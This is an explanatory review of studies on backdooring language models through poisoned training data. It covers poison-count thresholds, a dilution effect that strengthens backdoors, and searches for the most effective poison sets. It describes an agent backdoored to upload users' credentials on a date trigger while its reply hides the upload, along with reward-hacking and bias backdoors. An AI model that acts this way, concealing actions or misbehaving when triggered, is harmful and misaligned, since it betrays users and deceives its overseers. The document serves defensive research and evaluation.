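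In the Llama experiments, poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through training. Placing them all at the start was mostly ineffective, because the clean training that followed weakened the backdoor. Placing them all at the end worked with 100 or more examples but not with 20. People who only contribute data rarely control its order, so an even spread is probably the realistic case.

The same study trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, says this result concerns simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours.

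### What the matched refusals leave open

In the experiments on harmful requests, the number of clean harmful examples always equalled the number of poisoned ones. For example, a training set with 20 poisoned examples also had 20 refusals of untriggered harmful requests. Only the number of ordinary instructions varied independently. These contain no harmful requests, so training on them doesn't directly teach the model when to refuse.

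The Llama results therefore show that unrelated clean data barely dilutes a backdoor, but not what happens when the contrasting refusals outnumber the poisoned examples or are absent. The German-switch experiment had no matched set, but its clean examples were all questions of the same general kind with English answers, so the model always had plenty of examples showing what to do without the trigger.

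*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for another backdoor that makes models comply with harmful requests. The threshold barely changed between training sets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples, or between models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The study also used equal numbers of poisoned examples and refusals, so it supports the finding about the number of poisoned examples but leaves the same gap.

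### A sweep on a model that issues commands

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the amounts of poisoned examples and contrasting clean examples separately. It studied an agent, a model that completes tasks by issuing commands, known as tool calls, to other software. In this scenario, the attacker trains the agent and publishes it for others to download. When the date in the agent's context reaches a chosen year, the agent makes the tool call the user asked for and adds another that uploads the user's credentials. Its reply mentions only the requested work.

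The experimenters had language models write roughly 9,000 conversations about software tasks, then made two copies of each. The poisoned copy had the chosen year and the extra command. The benign copy had an earlier year and no extra command, but was otherwise identical. They put about a third of the conversations in the training set and kept the rest for testing.

Training on all 3,181 pairs gave Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, an ASR of 99.6% and a spillover rate of 0.3%. A control trained on only the benign copies never issued the extra command. With greedy decoding, none of the poisoned model's replies mentioned the upload, while the original model, given the same command and its result, mentioned it over 90% of the time. The poisoned model had learned this omission from its training replies, which came unchanged from the benign conversations.

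Pallakonda and colleagues trained 161 versions of Qwen3-4B, varying the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of benign examples from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if the attack success rate was at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this threshold, even when poisoned examples made up almost half of the training set. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. It showed no steady trend when they grouped the runs by the poisoned share of the training set.

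This is good evidence that the share of poisoned data is not the deciding factor, but the benign data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the Llama experiments. Chance also had a large effect near the threshold. In one setting, four runs that differed only in their random seed had ASRs ranging from 23% to 99.7%. Their final training losses were within 0.007 of one another, so a developer could not have told from the loss which models had a reliable backdoor.

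Training on more benign examples made the attack harder to notice without making it less successful. Of the 36 installed models trained on at least as many benign examples as poisoned ones, 31 issued the malicious command on at most 2% of untriggered requests. Of the 27 trained on more poisoned than benign examples, only 7 met that threshold. Most of the others had learned the command but not when to withhold it.

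### Why the thresholds run from ten to a thousand

The published thresholds differ widely, and they don't measure the same thing.

| Experiment | Target behaviour | Standard of success | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, Llama | Complying with harmful requests | ASR of 80%, by the fitted formula | 30 to 34 |
| Tan and colleagues | Complying with harmful requests | ASR stops rising | About 50 |
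| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo | Switching to German | ASR above 80% | 50 to 90 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Adding a malicious command | ASR of at least 90% | At least 750, more often about 1,000 |

Sun and colleagues gave each model in their benchmark only ten poisoned examples, which made it mention a chosen name or word on some of the targeted tasks. In preference learning, Fu and colleagues found that the effect of poisoning grows with the logarithm of the share of poisoned data, with no fixed threshold.

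Differences in target behaviour probably explain much of the spread. A chat model can already write the answers it has learned to refuse, so the poison only has to connect the trigger with an existing ability. The *SilentCall* agent has to reproduce a long command it has never seen, add it to the correct command, and do so only when one number in the date has the right value. But no experiment has varied only the behaviour, so its share of the spread is unknown.

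The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, affects how many poisoned examples are needed. In the German-switch experiment with 1,000 training examples, Souly and colleagues needed 20 poisoned examples to exceed 80% at the highest learning rate they tried and 90 at the lowest. The number of epochs, or passes through the data, also matters, because two passes over 500 poisoned examples expose the model to poison 1,000 times. *SilentCall* used two epochs and a learning rate four times that of the main Llama experiments. Both should have reduced the number of poisoned examples it needed, so neither explains why it needed so many. The learning rates may not be directly comparable, though, because *SilentCall* trained only LoRA's small added matrices.

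The threshold can also depend heavily on how success is defined. In a set of 1,000 examples, the Llama formula gives 17 poisoned examples for an ASR of 50% and 30 for an ASR of 80%. It levels off at 86% and never reaches 90%, so by the standard used for *SilentCall*, a model that followed the formula would never count as backdoored, however many poisoned examples it was trained on. The *SilentCall* run with an ASR of 23% counted as a failure, although the resulting model would have stolen credentials on almost a quarter of triggered requests. Even if the threshold is 750, then, 700 poisoned examples may still do harm.

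### Poison that works only after dilution

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that removing all the clean data can almost completely remove the attack's effect, so the number of poisoned examples is not all that matters. They named the phenomenon after the claim in homeopathy, a pseudoscience, that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

Their main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output doesn't show the trait. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers, which it did without using any German words. These lists were the poisoned data, and every request for them included one particular first name, the trigger. The same model wrote the clean lists without the German instruction, in response to requests with other names or no name. The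 experimenters then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on the lists and gave them everyday prompts, such as a request for a short story.

| Training data | German answers when the trigger name appears |
|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0% |
| The same 5,000, for as many training steps as the largest mixture | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned lists | At most 4% |
| 5,000 poisoned lists and 100,000 clean lists | 72% |

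The models trained on the mixture in the table gave no German answers to questions that contained a different name or no name. The second and third rows serve as controls, because adding clean data also lengthens training. Neither training longer on the same poisoned data nor using twenty times as much of it had an effect comparable to adding clean data.

The effect appeared only when the clean data resembled the poisoned data. In a separate set of runs with 10,000 poisoned lists, adding 20,000 clean lists led the model to answer in German 34% of the time, while adding 20,000 general instructions instead led to no German answers. Removing the names from all the examples also eliminated the effect in all nine settings tested.

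Clarke and colleagues also kept the training set at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate of German answers was zero when all the lists were clean or all were poisoned, and it peaked at 59% when 30% were poisoned. In a second, independent set of runs, the rate at that share was 37%, so the height of the peak is uncertain. Each run's rate comes from 50 answers, and most settings had three runs.

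Two other experiments indicate that adding clean data can also strengthen a backdoor outside subliminal learning. Fine-tuning on outdated bird names can lead a model to write as if it lived in the 19th century. With 600 such examples, Qwen3-8B did this in 8% of its answers when the trigger name appeared. After 20,000 examples with current bird names and other users' names were added, it did so in 72%. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, adding correctly labelled examples of some digits without the trigger raised a backdoor's success rate on other digits from 10% to 60%. Adding the same number of clean examples of those other digits instead lowered it to 6%.

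### From 7% to 16% misaligned answers

The experiment most relevant to safety used examples of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the stated scoring rule without doing the task properly, such as by filling a definition with keywords because the grader counts them. Clarke and colleagues paired these examples with an inoculation prompt, an instruction that openly asks for the unwanted behaviour during training. Developers use such prompts hoping that the model will connect the behaviour with the instruction and avoid it otherwise. In this experiment, the prompt was the trigger. The clean examples were the original model's answers to similar tasks under a standard assistant prompt.

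Every training set had 970 examples, so all the runs took the same number of steps. When all 970 examples were poisoned, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when the inoculation prompt was present, compared with 4.3% for the original model. With 194 poisoned examples and 776 clean ones, the rate rose to 15.7%, and the answers included dangerous medical advice and suggestions for crimes. The rate was 4.5% under the standard prompt, so an ordinary safety test using that prompt would have revealed little of this misalignment.

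Training on a fifth of the poisoned data therefore produced more misaligned answers than training on the full amount. However, this evidence comes from one model, and the three runs in each setting shared a training set. The experimenters also reported each run at the epoch with the most misaligned answers. This inflates the rates somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the rise, since models trained only on clean data reached 5.4% under the same procedure.

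The paper states several other limits:

- It covers two small open language models and a digit classifier. It did not test larger models with full fine-tuning, or pre-training.
- The control for longer training in the German experiment covers the two ends of the range but not the mixtures in between.
- The judge in the bird-name experiment was lenient. When a person checked 220 answers that it had marked as 19th-century, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona.
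- Most experiments used the same trigger name and didn't test similar names, so near-trigger accuracy is unknown.

In another experiment by the same group, training on risky financial advice alone made a model misaligned on all kinds of questions. When the group added a trigger to the poisoned examples and mixed in general instructions, the misalignment was confined to triggered prompts. Clean data also helped confine the behaviour to triggered requests in *SilentCall*.

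### A regression account

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a statistical model that fits data while keeping its weights small. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so either could be the source of the trait. The clean data shows that the task alone doesn't produce the trait.

The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from the experiments. Suppose that a poisoned example has a task feature of size 3 and a trigger feature of size 1. The task feature is larger because the whole request reflects the task, while the trigger is just one name. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score for the trait. To fit the poisoned examples, the score must be 1:

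3 × (task weight) + 1 × (trigger weight) = 1

Many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is 0.3 for the task and 0.1 for the trigger. An everyday question that includes the trigger but not the task therefore scores only 0.1, so the model appears not to have learned the trait.

A clean example has the task feature but should score 0, which adds a second equation:

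3 × (task weight) = 0

The task weight must now be 0, so the trigger weight has to rise to 1. The same everyday question scores 1 instead of 0.1, although the poisoned examples haven't changed.

The full model allows for limited data and imperfect resemblance. If n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones, the fraction of the trait that the model attributes to the trigger is

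L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here q runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poisoned task, to 1, for the same task without the trigger. The constants a and c express how strongly the penalty on large weights limits the task weight and the trigger weight. a is much smaller because a large feature needs only a small weight. With the paper's illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1), 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 0.03 on their own and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples. The account assumes that the rate of German answers rises with L, though L isn't itself that rate.

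Measurements inside the network are consistent with this explanation. Clarke and colleagues identified the direction in which the model's internal state moves when it is told to answer in German. Training only on poison shifted the state slightly in that direction on all prompts, with or without the trigger name. Training on the mixture shifted it about six times as far in that direction when the name appeared, and almost at right angles to that direction on other prompts. These measurements come from one model of each kind.

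Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model, learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data. With 200,000 lists, it did so every time the name appeared. These results contradict the regression, which implies that poison alone should have little effect, however much of it there is.

### Whether the two findings conflict

The regression formula suggests that the experiments on count and on dilution are compatible. With plenty of closely matching clean data, the last term is close to zero, so L depends almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. When the added data is unrelated, q is 0, so adding more of it doesn't change L. The German-switch experiment on GPT-3.5-Turbo resembles the first case, and the ordinary instructions in the Llama experiment resemble the second. Neither experiment tested poisoned data without contrasting examples, the condition in which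 dilution mattered.

*SilentCall* came closer to that condition, but its smallest training sets still had 795 benign conversations. Its agents were also tested on requests of the same kind as their training data, unlike the models that learned from number lists and then answered everyday questions. This probably explains why a shortage of clean data showed up differently in the test results. In the illustration, an input with the task but no trigger scores 0.9 after training on poison alone and 0 after the clean examples are added. A model that associates the behaviour with the task will therefore misbehave without the trigger when tested on that task, but will seem unaffected when tested on something else. The regression doesn't explain why precision in *SilentCall* fell when poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, because spillover in the formula depends mainly on the number of clean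 examples.

The dilution experiments also suggest that the attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, Clarke and colleagues got no German answers from 400 poisoned lists, 18% from 500 and 70% from 1,500. Near that minimum, adding clean data could weaken the effect. With 500 poisoned lists, two runs produced 10% and 24% German answers with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned lists, no such decline appeared even with 400,000 clean ones. Dilution may therefore protect a model when there is barely enough poisoned data for the attack to work, but it is unreliable when there is somewhat more.

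On this evidence, the number of poisoned examples predicts success much better than their share of the training set, provided that the set also contains clean examples of the same kind. A direct test would repeat the Llama experiment with a fixed number of poisoned examples and vary the number of untriggered refusals from none to many, but none of these studies did this. The results already matter for a developer who checks a contributed dataset by fine-tuning a trial model on it alone. In the German experiment, that check would have found no backdoor, but the same 5,000 examples would have produced a working one once the developer added them to the rest of the training data.

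## Comparisons across models, attack designs and choices of poisoned examples

Two attackers who each add ten poisoned examples to the same dataset can get very different results. One may want a single mention of a singer in a long story, while the other wants five mentions of a year in a short poem. They may also pick different inputs to poison. Experiments that vary only the amount of data hold these choices constant, so their thresholds apply to one attack design and one way of picking examples. Other studies fix the amount of data and vary the model, the design or the examples. Success rates in these studies vary so much that the average is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

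### Sixteen designs on twelve models

Sun and colleagues built PoisonForge to compare designs of task-level poisoning under equal conditions. Each training set has 1,000 ordinary examples, 50 from each of 20 tasks, and ten poisoned examples from a targeted task that isn't among the 20. The targeted task is writing a poem from a title, writing a story around given facts, or expanding the summary of an event into a story. The designs differ in four ways:

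- the target is a year, an animal, a place or a person's name;
- it is either one fixed string, such as "Guatemala", or any member of a category, such as the countries of Central America;
- each poisoned answer mentions it once or five times;
- the answers are about 100, 500 or 1,000 words long.

The main comparison uses only 500-word poems, which leaves 16 combinations of the other three features. The experimenters used LoRA to train 12 open models, with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, for six passes over the data.

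The mean attack success rate (ASR) across all models and designs was 38.8%. The most effective design had an ASR above 70% for every model except Mistral-7B, whose maximum was 57.1%. The highest ASR, 91.5%, came from Qwen-3-8B when each poisoned poem mentioned five years.

Mean spillover was 0.47%, but Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B averaged 1.38% and 1.33%, and the highest rate for any combination of model and design was 6.6%. Scores on three capability benchmarks changed by an average of one percentage point and at most 3.4 points. The experimenters ran those benchmarks on only one of the 16 designs, though it was among the most effective.

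The set-up probably helps the attack, because the 20 ordinary tasks exclude the targeted one. Every poem in the training set is therefore poisoned, and no example teaches the model to write a poem without the target. A real instruction dataset would probably contain clean poems too, and these would push the ASR down towards the poisoned share of the poems. A person reading the data might also notice the fixed targets, which appeared in capital letters, although Sun and colleagues describe the poisoned answers as indistinguishable from ordinary examples.

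### What made a design effective

Mentioning the target five times in each poisoned answer, instead of once, raised the ASR from 26.0% to 57.7% for fixed strings and from 21.1% to 50.4% for categories. Every case used ten poisoned examples, so the number of examples alone doesn't measure how much poisoning the model received.

Whether a fixed string or a category worked better depended on the kind of target. With five mentions per example, the results for years and names went in opposite directions:

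| Target | Fixed string | Any member of the category |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 64.5% | 77.9% |
| Person's name | 50.4% | 12.7% |

The models' outputs suggest why. The ten poisoned poems contained only seven different years, but the trained models used 39 on average, 82% of which were absent from the poisoned data. The models had learned to mention years in general. With names, they used only four to nine of the 86 on the list, mostly the two or three they had seen in training. Sun and colleagues think that years form a small, regular set that a model can recognise from a few examples, while names are too varied for this.

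The evidence that models learned the general category is weaker for animals. Models often named animals that did not appear in the poisoned poems, but poems mention animals anyway, and the ASR has no clean baseline to subtract.

Pooling the results nearly erases the reversal. Sun and colleagues calculated rank correlations, which range from −1 to 1, with positive values here meaning that categories work better than fixed strings. The correlation was +0.40 for years, −0.25 for names and −0.45 for animals, but −0.06 for all targets together. A tester who looked only at the pooled figure would conclude that choosing between categories and fixed strings made little difference.

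Longer answers were harder to poison. With one mention of a fixed string, the ASR averaged 33.7% for poems of 100 words, 26.0% for 500 words and 11.4% for 1,000 words. For names, it fell from 31.4% at the shortest length to 2.4% at the longest. Sun and colleagues attribute this to dilution, since one word makes up a smaller part of a longer answer.

In a test of the dilution explanation on Qwen-2-7B, always placing the target near the start of the poisoned answer raised the ASR at 1,000 words from 13.2% to 45.6% for a year and from 15.4% to 55.6% for a country. However, a single word makes up the same share of an answer wherever it appears, so dilution alone can't explain the gain. A predictable position may be easier to learn. The ASR also declined less regularly with length in this model than in the averages. For the year, it was 35.1% at 100 words, 4.4% at 500 and 13.2% at 1,000.

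The targeted task mattered about as much as the design. Mean ASR was 38.8% for poems, 22.0% for stories expanded from a summary and 12.3% for stories built around given facts. A story that has to cover a list of facts leaves less room for an unrelated name than a poem written from a three-word title.

### Model size and training method

Sun and colleagues found almost no relation between model size and ASR. Across 864 combinations of model, task and design, the rank correlation was 0.06, and it stayed close to zero after they controlled for the other variables. This is good evidence that size matters less than design, but it only weakly supports the claim that size has no effect. The results come from only 12 models, and only two have more than 9 billion parameters. Both belong to the Qwen-2 family, in which mean ASR on poems was 30.1% at 3 billion parameters, 37.1% at 7 billion, 52.2% at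 14 billion and 47.6% at 32 billion. The larger Qwen-3 model was also easier to poison than the smaller one, although the larger Gemma model was slightly harder to poison than the smaller one. In the AutoPoison experiments, larger models within one family were also more prone to brand insertion. Differences between families could hide a moderate effect of size in a sample this small.

The comparison of training methods has a more serious problem, because the learning rates also differed. On three models, LoRA applied to the attention layers gave a mean ASR of 43.1%, while full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, gave 4.7%. Sun and colleagues attribute this gap to full fine-tuning spreading the effect of the poison over many more weights. But they also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA (0.0001) than for full fine-tuning (0.00001). In experiments by Souly and colleagues,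 the lowest learning rate required more than four times as many poisoned examples as the highest. The fully fine-tuned models may therefore have learned less from all their training data, including the poisoned examples. People often use higher learning rates with LoRA, so the gap may be realistic, but it doesn't show that full fine-tuning protects a model.

The effect of changing how the loss is calculated is easier to isolate, because the other reported settings stayed the same. Developers usually train a model to predict only the answers. When Sun and colleagues also trained the same three models to predict the instructions, mean ASR fell from 38.6% to 17.7%. The drop ranged from 7 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B to 33 for Qwen-2-7B. This might be an easy way to weaken this kind of attack, although three models are too few to rely on.

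### Predicting success on a new task

Training a model for every possible attack is expensive, so Sun and colleagues tried to predict an attack's success from its design. They trained a classifier on the poem experiments to sort designs into low (below 20%), medium and high (above 50%) success rates. It was right 71.2% of the time for models that weren't in its training data. Its accuracy fell to 47.9% and 37.8% on the two story tasks, because it predicted that the attacks would work as well as they had on poems.

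They then added the average length of the task's input, which is 3 words for poems, 35 for event summaries and 56 for lists of facts. Accuracy on the story tasks rose to 74.7% and 82.6%. But they also changed the training data, so the classifier was trained on two tasks before predicting the third. The gain may come partly from training on another story task with low success rates. With only three tasks, input length takes three values and works much like a label for the task.

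A fourth task, writing dialogue, doesn't fit the pattern well. Its inputs average 126 words, yet its mean ASR was 17.1%, higher than for the fact-based stories. Across the four tasks, the rank correlation between input length and ASR is −0.80. If the tasks were ordered at random, a negative correlation at least that strong would occur one time in six. It is plausible that open-ended tasks are easier to poison, but these data can't support numerical forecasts for new tasks.

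In another small experiment, Sun and colleagues doubled the poisoned examples from 10 to 20 for one model on the fact-based stories. The ASR rose in seven of eight designs but fell from 19.6% to 9.0% in the eighth. Adding poisoned examples should not weaken an attack, so the particular examples in each sample, which the classifier does not take into account, may explain the drop.

### The same number of examples, chosen differently

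Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, measured how much the choice of poisoned examples matters. They held the model, the clean data, the trigger, the target behaviour and the number of poisoned examples constant, and varied only which requests they poisoned from a pool of 800 or 900. Across three backdoors in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the ASR ranged from 3% to 80%.

The main experiments used small datasets of 100 or 200 clean examples and two to five poisoned ones. Each training step used the whole dataset, which removed random variation from the order of examples. The experimenters trained a second model on the results of earlier runs to predict which sets of poisoned examples would work, then tested the most promising sets.

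| Behaviour when the trigger appears | Mean of random sets | Best of 1,500 random sets | Set found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 4% | 39% | 72% |
| Answering with a destructive command | 39% | 76% | 92% |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | 28% | 52% | 67% |

The random trials and the search used 1,500 training runs each. Muhamed and colleagues chose the winning sets on one group of prompts and measured the ASR on another, so a lucky match with the test prompts doesn't explain the gap. However, they report the best of several versions of the search for each behaviour, which may make the search look slightly better than it is.

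The gap between random and selected sets of poisoned examples was similar in larger training runs, with about 1,000 clean examples and five or nine poisoned ones. Random sets averaged 20%, 29% and 34% for the three behaviours, and selected sets reached 80%, 69% and 58%. The gap also appeared in Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model that the experimenters could train only through a commercial service. With two poisoned examples, random sets averaged 16%, the best of 200 random sets reached 46%, and the search found one that reached 72%.

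The difference was much smaller in a simulated shop, where the experimenters poisoned a shopping agent to buy one expensive item whenever a user asked for trainers. The selected set succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 84% for the best of 750 random sets. This experiment used full fine-tuning with only two poisoned examples, which is further reason to doubt that full fine-tuning alone protects a model.

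The 3% to 80% range probably overstates how much selection matters when there are many poisoned examples. Muhamed and colleagues used the smallest number of poisoned examples that had some effect, so that the choice of examples could make a difference. Near that threshold, small changes can determine whether a backdoor forms, as the runs with different random seeds in *SilentCall* also showed. With several hundred poisoned examples, most random sets may work about equally well.

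How well a selected set works also depends partly on the model. When the experimenters used sets selected for Llama-3-8B to poison nine other models, the best of ten selected sets beat the best of ten random ones on six of the nine models for two of the behaviours, but on only four for the destructive command. An attacker who doesn't know which model a developer will train therefore benefits less from searching for a good set.

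### Why random sets miss the worst case

An average-case test estimates the mean attack success rate (ASR) of models trained on random poison sets. A worst-case test looks for the highest ASR from any poison set an attacker could use. The two results can differ widely when sets that produce a high ASR are rare.

For the refusal backdoor, 82% of random sets had an ASR of zero. A tester who tried three random sets would have about a 55% chance (0.82³) of seeing no effect, and one who tried ten would still have about a 14% chance. The mean ASR of 4% is a poor summary of individual sets, because most scored zero and the rest averaged about 22%.

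Trying more random sets of poisoned examples raises the chance of finding a strong one only slowly. That chance follows the same formula as the chance of at least one hit in several samples. A pool of 900 examples contains about 27 billion possible sets of four. If one set in 10,000 were dangerously strong, there would be 2.7 million such sets, but 1,500 random trials would have only a 14% chance of finding one. A 95% chance would take about 30,000 trials. At three minutes each, the time Muhamed and colleagues give for their small runs, that is about two months on a single processor.

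Poisoned examples interact, so testing them one at a time doesn't reliably find the best set. In the refusal experiment, the four examples that worked best individually gave an ASR of 49% together, while a set built up by testing combinations reached 76%. Four copies of the single best example gave 0%. Among standard methods for estimating each example's influence on a model, the strongest averaged 56% across the three behaviours when the experimenters tested its 1,500 top-ranked sets, compared with 77% for the search over combinations.

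An attacker can afford such a search, since Muhamed and colleagues estimate that their computing cost roughly $75 to $150. However, the attacker needs to train and test copies of the model, or a similar one, on data like the developer's. Someone who can only submit a few examples to an unknown training run has to guess, so the average over random sets is the more realistic figure for that attacker.

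Conclusions about safeguards also depend on this choice. When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data, kept their selected sets and trained on the whole dataset at each step, the ASR fell to 0%. When they instead used small random batches, as ordinary training does, some seeds gave an ASR of up to 71% on the same data. A safeguard tested on one poison set and one training run could therefore appear to work by luck.

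### What a tester should report about selection

Muhamed and colleagues conclude that claims about a model's vulnerability should state how much effort the attacker put into choosing the poison. In practice, a tester could report:

- how many poison sets they tried, the size of the pool, and whether they chose the sets at random or by search;
- the median and range of the ASR across sets, and the share of sets that had no effect;
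- the highest ASR, together with the number of training runs it took to find it;
- the winning set's ASR on new prompts and after retraining with several new seeds;
- whether the search used the model under test or a substitute.

The highest attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many sets of poisoned examples the tester tried. A maximum of 40% after five random sets suggests that stronger sets are easy to find, while the same maximum after a long search is more reassuring. The maximums for two models are comparable only if the tester put the same effort into searching on each.

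PoisonForge reports both a mean and a maximum across attack designs rather than across poison sets. Its mean of 38.8% depends on which designs Sun and colleagues included. Half of the designs mention the target only once per example, and leaving those out would raise the mean to about 54%. An attacker has no reason to pick a design at random, so the maximum for each model is closer to the real threat. That maximum may still be too low, because the main results use only one sample of ten poisoned examples for each design.

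### Attack methods and misleading success rates

Published attack methods are also hard to compare because a rate from one task may mean something different on another. In *ELBA-Bench*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran over 1,300 experiments with 12 attack methods, 18 datasets and 12 language models. Seven of the methods fine-tune a small set of weights, and the other five manipulate the prompt or the documents a model retrieves, without changing the weights.

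The fine-tuning methods usually, but not always, did better on classification tasks. Some of the lowest rates are easy to misread. One method, adapted from *BadNets*, trains the model to give a chosen label when a trigger word appears. The table below shows its ASR on Llama-2-7B-Chat, alongside the share of inputs to which an unpoisoned model would give the chosen label if all labels were equally common in the test data.

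| Dataset | Number of labels | Expected from an honest model | BadNets method | Instruction method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | 50% | 51.5% | 100% |
| SMS (spam) | 2 | 50% | 54.0% | 100% |
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 25% | 27.4% | 100% |
| DBpedia (types of entity) | 14 | 7% | 7.9% | 100% |

The attack seems to have had almost no effect on any of the four datasets. Although the ASRs of 51.5% on film reviews and 7.9% on DBpedia differ widely, both are about what an unpoisoned model would produce. The instruction method from *Instructions as Backdoors* by Xu and colleagues clearly worked on all four.

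A perfect ASR can be just as misleading. On the spam dataset, one attack on Llama-2-13B-Chat reached 100%, but the model's accuracy on ordinary messages was 50%. The model had apparently started labeling every message the same way, so the high ASR reflected a broken classifier rather than a backdoor.

Liu and colleagues also measured how often a false trigger sets off the behaviour, which is the reverse of near-trigger accuracy. The Composite Backdoor Attack splits its trigger into several words and is meant to work only when all of them are present. On a dataset of tweets, it reached an ASR of 100% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, but false triggers also worked 99% of the time. In Mistral-7B, both figures were 100%. On a dataset of emotions, false triggers worked about a third of the time in both models, so the attack's precision varied by task.

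No method was best across all tasks. Virtual prompt injection trains a model on answers that another model wrote under a hidden instruction, so that the trained model behaves as if it had received the instruction itself. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, this method had the highest success rate for inserting faulty code, at 96%, but the lowest for compliance with harmful requests, at 15%. A developer who tested only one attack on one task could easily conclude that a vulnerable model was safe. The benchmark covers mostly models from 2023 and 2024 and doesn't test defences, so its rankings may not hold for newer systems.

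### When the model's builder is the attacker

Most of these experiments model an outsider who slips poisoned examples into someone else's data and has to keep them inconspicuous. A company or group that builds its own model and wants it to favour a cause doesn't have to hide them. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) at the University of Waterloo studied this case in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*. They trained Llama-2 chat models to be negative or positive about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI, with poisoned examples making up 5%, 33%, 50% or 100% of the training data.

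The comparison covered five attacks in over 1,000 evaluations. Two of the attacks are triggered by chosen words and three by the topic itself. A language model scored the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1, and the original 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.13. These averages measure how negative the answers were, not what share of them were negative.

Virtual prompt injection produced the most negative answers, with a mean score of 0.37, or 0.48 when each poisoned answer was a normal answer followed by a biased one. The other attacks averaged between 0.17 and 0.29. Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers generally work better than word triggers for negative bias. But virtual prompt injection was also the only attack whose training answers came from GPT-4, a stronger model. Plain supervised fine-tuning with a topic trigger and answers from Llama-2 averaged 0.21, about the same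 as the word-triggered attacks. The source of the answers may therefore explain much of the difference, as Das and colleagues suggest.

A larger share of poisoned data didn't always make the bias stronger. On the topic of OpenAI, virtual prompt injection scored 0.51 with 5% of the data poisoned and 0.49 with 100%. Plain fine-tuning on the same topic scored between 0.14 and 0.17 at the lower shares, but 0.58 when all the data was poisoned. The fully poisoned data had no ordinary examples of how to answer on other topics. The study didn't measure sentiment on unrelated subjects, so the 0.58 could reflect a model that had become negative in general.

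Attempts to create positive bias had almost no effect. The lowest score was 0.10, just 0.03 below the original model's. Das and colleagues suggest that the model was already positive about these topics and that positive answers are harder to learn. As evidence, they show that the original model gave the positive training answers a lower probability than the negative ones. The scale may also have missed an effect, because it measures only negativity, from none to extreme, so a neutral answer and a glowing one can both score close to 0.

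Most of the poisoned models stayed within 0.05 of the original's score of 0.46 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Most of the exceptions were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference learning that uses pairs of answers without a separate reward model. One DPO model had the highest negativity score for any attack on the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.61 on Joe Biden, but scored only 0.21 on MMLU, below the 0.25 expected from random guessing on four-option questions. The attack had badly damaged the model, so the judge may have been scoring broken text as well as bias.

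A buyer who distrusts the builder could try to remove the bias without knowing the trigger. Das and colleagues tested two methods. One fine-tunes the model to make its internal processing more consistent, but this lowered MMLU scores considerably and left much of the negativity from virtual prompt injection. The other compares each word's probability with that from a second model and replaces suspicious words. It worked better and reduced accuracy only slightly, but the buyer must already have a second model they trust and keep both models in memory.

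### Benchmark gains in poisoned models

Many studies treat an unchanged benchmark score as a sign that a poisoned model will pass as normal. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which the score rises. An attacker publishes training data advertised as improving results on a popular benchmark, and developers who want a higher score train on it, which also puts the backdoor in their models.

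The experiments covered multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and open-ended answers, with two small models and five scenarios. Poisoned examples made up 2%, 5% or 10% of the training data, depending on the task. Benchmark scores rose in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario, and the attack success rate was between 82% and 100%.

In four of the five scenarios, the attacker controls the benchmark's test questions, so a higher score partly reflects answers or hints the model has seen in training. In the remaining scenario, which is more worrying, the attacker poisons only the training data and leaves the benchmark untouched. Scores still rose by 2.3 to 37.3 points, with an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 91%.

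These gains don't show that poison improves a model. Wu and colleagues compared most of the trained models with the same model before fine-tuning, and the rest with a model trained on general data. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the poison, because the poisoned training sets also contained clean examples relevant to the benchmark, from about 1,000 in the open-ended task to 19,000 in the multiple-choice task. These clean examples could explain the whole improvement. When they increased the share of poison and left the benchmark untouched, the gain shrank, so the poison probably lowered the score. A developer who sees only the final improvement can't detect this loss, because they don't have the clean version of the dataset for comparison.

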